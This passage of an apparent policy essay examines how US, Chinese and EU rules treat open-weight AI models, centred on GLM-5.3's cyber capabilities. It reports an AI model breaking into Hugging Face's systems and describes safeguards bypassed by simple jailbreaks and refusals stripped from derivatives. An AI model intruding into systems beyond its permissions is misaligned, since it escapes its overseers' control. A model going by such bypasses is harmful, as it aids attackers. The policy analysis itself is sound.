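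The difference between the two accounts matters less for Chinese developers, because a voluntary American review could not compel them to take part. The American government tests their models after release instead. CAISI, the government's centre for testing AI, published its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) on 8 July, 22 days after Z.AI released the weights.

At the end of September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" with the White House. According to Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, they promised to:

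- monitor their models' capabilities and alignment
- give their oversight staff enough power to stop models breaking into other systems, as OpenAI's had done at Hugging Face in July
- accept independent audits
- have a committee of the board review the company's own progress reports

The White House announced no way to enforce the agreement. Trump called it "morally binding", and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called it a start. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center objected that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the harm.

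Duball's account of the Joint Commitment does not cover derivatives or hubs, and Dahlkamp and colleagues mention no duty for either in the June order or the August framework. The Joint Commitment may still affect some open-weight models indirectly, because Google, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI all publish weights and an auditor could examine such a model before its release. After release, a company cannot monitor copies on other people's computers. Nvidia has agreed to buy Hugging Face, but a promise about its own models would not oblige it to check the models that other people upload there.

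### The reasons for exempting open models

The White House has not published its reasons with the framework. According to Dahlkamp and colleagues, the administration wanted to limit security risks without regulating so heavily that the United States lost the AI race to China. Congress had a similar aim. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) describes a September bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones. The argument is that if a review delays only American models, companies will build on Chinese ones.

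That is a good reason to keep a review short, but a weaker reason to have none. Z.AI held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks of safety testing in August and still released the strongest open-weight model for hacking. A company choosing a model for customer service would hardly notice a two-week delay.

Supporters of open models also argue that openness helps research and spreads power. In *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk* (2026), Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute says the clearest argument for openness is that it prevents a mass concentration of power. But a developer can still release the weights after a model passes a review, so these benefits would count against a review only if it often ended with the developer withholding them.

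Small developers have a better claim to an exemption, because a three-person company may have nobody to deal with government testers. Openness also benefits small users. According to Baptista and Chen, Z.AI argued that advanced cyber defence tools should be available to smaller security teams and maintainers of open-source software. But exempting all models below a certain level of ability would spare the three-person company just as well, without also excusing a very capable open-weight model from Meta or Nvidia.

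The exemption also rested on the belief that open models were less dangerous because they were less capable. Dahlkamp and colleagues wrote on 5 August that open models did not yet match the best American ones. Nine days later Z.AI announced GLM-5.3, which scored 84.5 per cent on CyberGym, a test of how well models find known security flaws. Axios reports that this beat Anthropic's Fable 5. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, responded within days by warning about open-weight models whose hacking skills were at or near the state of the art. OpenAI competes with Z.AI, so it has a commercial interest in that warning.

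A bigger problem is that the framework does not cover open-weight models. Review is most valuable for these models because a developer cannot recall them if testers miss a fault.

### What Anthropic found in GLM-5.3

In April 2026 Anthropic had restricted Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations because of its hacking ability. On 29 September Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, compared it with GLM-5.3, which anyone could by then download. Vonk (2026), in *Open weights, no brakes*, gives the main results:

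| Task | GLM-5.3 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Build a complete attack on a known flaw in Chrome's JavaScript engine | 50 of 410 attempts | 56 of 410 attempts |
| Take full control of an open-source program | 4% of 100 tasks | 6% of 100 tasks |

Gaps this small could easily be due to chance. Z.AI's previous model, GLM-5.2, had scored zero on the second task, as had Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. In a separate trial, one of Anthropic's researchers set GLM-5.3 to work on a popular browser for a day and spent less than an hour supervising it. The model found several previously unknown flaws and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer.

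The tests of GLM-5.3's safeguards matter most for uncensored models. Fasano and colleagues bypassed the safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time with simple techniques, without altering the weights. The same techniques all failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. A norm against removing refusals prevents little when the original model's refusals are so easy to bypass, and a developer can meet a checklist's requirement to "include safeguards" with ones that hardly work.

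Anthropic sells closed models and has an obvious interest in showing that a free competitor is dangerous. But other testers broadly agree with it about GLM-5.3's abilities. CAISI had already called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model to date. The security company Irregular ran 13 simulated multi-stage attacks, and GLM-5.3 completed three at least once, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). That was Irregular's best result for an openly available model, though GLM-5.3 still trailed the leading closed ones.

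It is less clear how much harm followed. Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, relays a reply from Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models. Lambert thought the case for banning them was weaker because nobody had publicly traced a serious attack to GLM-5.3 by 6 October, more than a month after its release. The lack of traced attacks does count against predictions of immediate disaster, but it's weak evidence about smaller attacks, because victims rarely learn which model an attacker used.

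Anthropic's decision to restrict Mythos Preview had a measurable benefit. Fasano and colleagues report that defenders used the model to find more than 10,000 flaws in important software before attackers had anything similar. They also accept that GLM-5.3 can help defenders. But one company's restraint could give defenders this advantage only until another company published a comparable model, which in this case took between four and five months.

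### Chinese models inside American products

In November 2026 the Republican chairs of two US House committees published the results of a seven-month investigation into American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. They also examined whether the United States offers a cheap enough alternative, according to the announcement of their findings, *Joint Investigation Report* (House Select Committee on China, 2026). They requested documents from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, the developer of the coding tool Cursor. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) lists customer assistance, coding and taking inventory among the uses the investigation found. These are ordinary business tasks, and the companies chose the models because they were cheap, effective and easy to adapt.

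The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) compares the models with equipment from Huawei, which Congress had to pay $5 billion to remove from American networks. A model is harder to find than a radio mast because somebody can download it, adapt it, rename it and build it into another product without disclosing its origin. Licence terms also disappear as people pass derivatives on, so anyone enforcing a rule that applies only to the original developer soon loses track of the model.

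The chairs also point to South Korea, where a hacker broke into several large banks and other financial institutions in late September and early October. According to public reports cited by the House Homeland Security Committee, the attacker used an open-source Chinese security-testing tool powered by a DeepSeek model. This is better evidence of real harm than any laboratory test. But the attack did not depend on GLM-5.3 alone, if at all, and the committee does not say whether anyone had removed the DeepSeek model's refusals.

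The chairs made 12 recommendations. Smalley reports that they want an American programme for open-weight models, systematic tests of Chinese ones, and a ban on Chinese models in federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. They also propose an AI bill of materials, a list of the models inside a product. If that list included the earlier models from which each one was derived, it could restore some of the information that model cards lose.

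Another idea would put the duty on the companies that use the models. The Treasury and the White House science office discussed requiring American companies to state on their websites that they use Chinese models, according to *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026). Officials hoped to discourage the use of Chinese models without new restrictions that would anger industry or Beijing. In November it was unclear whether the idea had much support.

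These proposals sort models by country of origin, which poorly predicts whether a model refuses harmful requests. They would require a label for Airbnb's customer-service agent, which runs on Alibaba's Qwen, but not for an uncensored derivative of an American model.

### What Chinese developers have promised

Z.AI, then called Zhipu, was the only company from mainland China among the 16 that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Wang and colleagues summarise the eight commitments' aims as better risk management, more accountability and enough transparency. Like the White House commitments, the Seoul commitments did not stop a company publishing weights.

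Z.AI did more for GLM-5.3 than it had to. Besides staging the release, it published the model's scores on two hacking tests. Baptista and Chen report that it also used systems to screen risky requests, monitored the model's work, and trained the model to reject malicious tasks. They also quote a view that Chinese companies were becoming more sophisticated in managing open-weight risks.

Of these, only the training is stored in the weights and so reaches people who download them. Anthropic's tests suggest that this training was weak. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts Z.AI's temporary restrictions with the permanent ones at OpenAI and Anthropic. Z.AI released the weights under an MIT licence after the two weeks.

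On paper, Z.AI probably kept its Seoul promises, because it assessed the risk, told the public about it and delayed the release. Partners with early access had two weeks to find and repair flaws before attackers got the same model as everyone else, whereas Anthropic's restrictions gave defenders months.

### Where European law draws the line

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is also voluntary, but it is tied to a binding law, the AI Act. Signatories face less paperwork than companies that demonstrate compliance with the Act in other ways. By January 2026, Amazon, Anthropic, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI had signed. xAI had signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta had refused to sign, and Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek had not signed.

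The Code's chapters on transparency and copyright apply to all developers of general-purpose models, but its chapter on safety and security covers only models with systemic risk. That chapter requires a developer to decide in advance how much risk it will accept, measure the risk of each new model and release the model only if the risk is below that level. Letting each developer set its own level is a weakness. The developer must consider at least four dangers: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of human control. Outside experts must normally test the model too.

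The AI Act exempts developers of open-source models from some of its requirements. A developer qualifies if its licence lets anyone use, change and share the model, and if it publishes the weights together with information about the model's design and use. It then does not have to prepare technical documents for the authorities or for companies that build on the model, but it still needs a copyright policy and must publish a summary of its training data.

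The exemption ends when a model poses systemic risk, and the European Commission can classify a model this way even if its training took fewer than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a developer also loses the exemption if it charges for the model or limits its use to research. So does a developer whose licence makes very large users negotiate separately. The House Homeland Security Committee reports that some new Chinese licences include this condition.

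GLM-5.3's MIT licence meets the European conditions. But if the model poses systemic risk, Z.AI must still evaluate it, reduce the risk and report serious incidents, as the developer of a closed model must. The American framework reportedly exempts open-weight models however capable they are.

Someone who modifies a model can legally become its developer. The Commission's guidelines suggest that this happens when the modification takes more than a third of the computation used to train the original. If the original took 6 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations, a plausible figure for a small model, the modifier would take on a developer's duties above 2 × 10<sup>23</sup>. A leading AI chip that performs 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second would complete about 6 × 10<sup>20</sup> in a week, less than 1/300 of that threshold.

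Removing refusals takes far too little computation to reach that threshold. The Commission calls the threshold only an indication, so a regulator could argue that a small alteration had greatly increased the risk, but a hobbyist who publishes an uncensored derivative can expect to have no obligations under these rules. The rules also give hubs no duties for models that others upload. The Code does, however, ask the original developer of a model with systemic risk to work out before release how the model could cause harm, and for an open-weight model any realistic scenario includes somebody removing the refusals.
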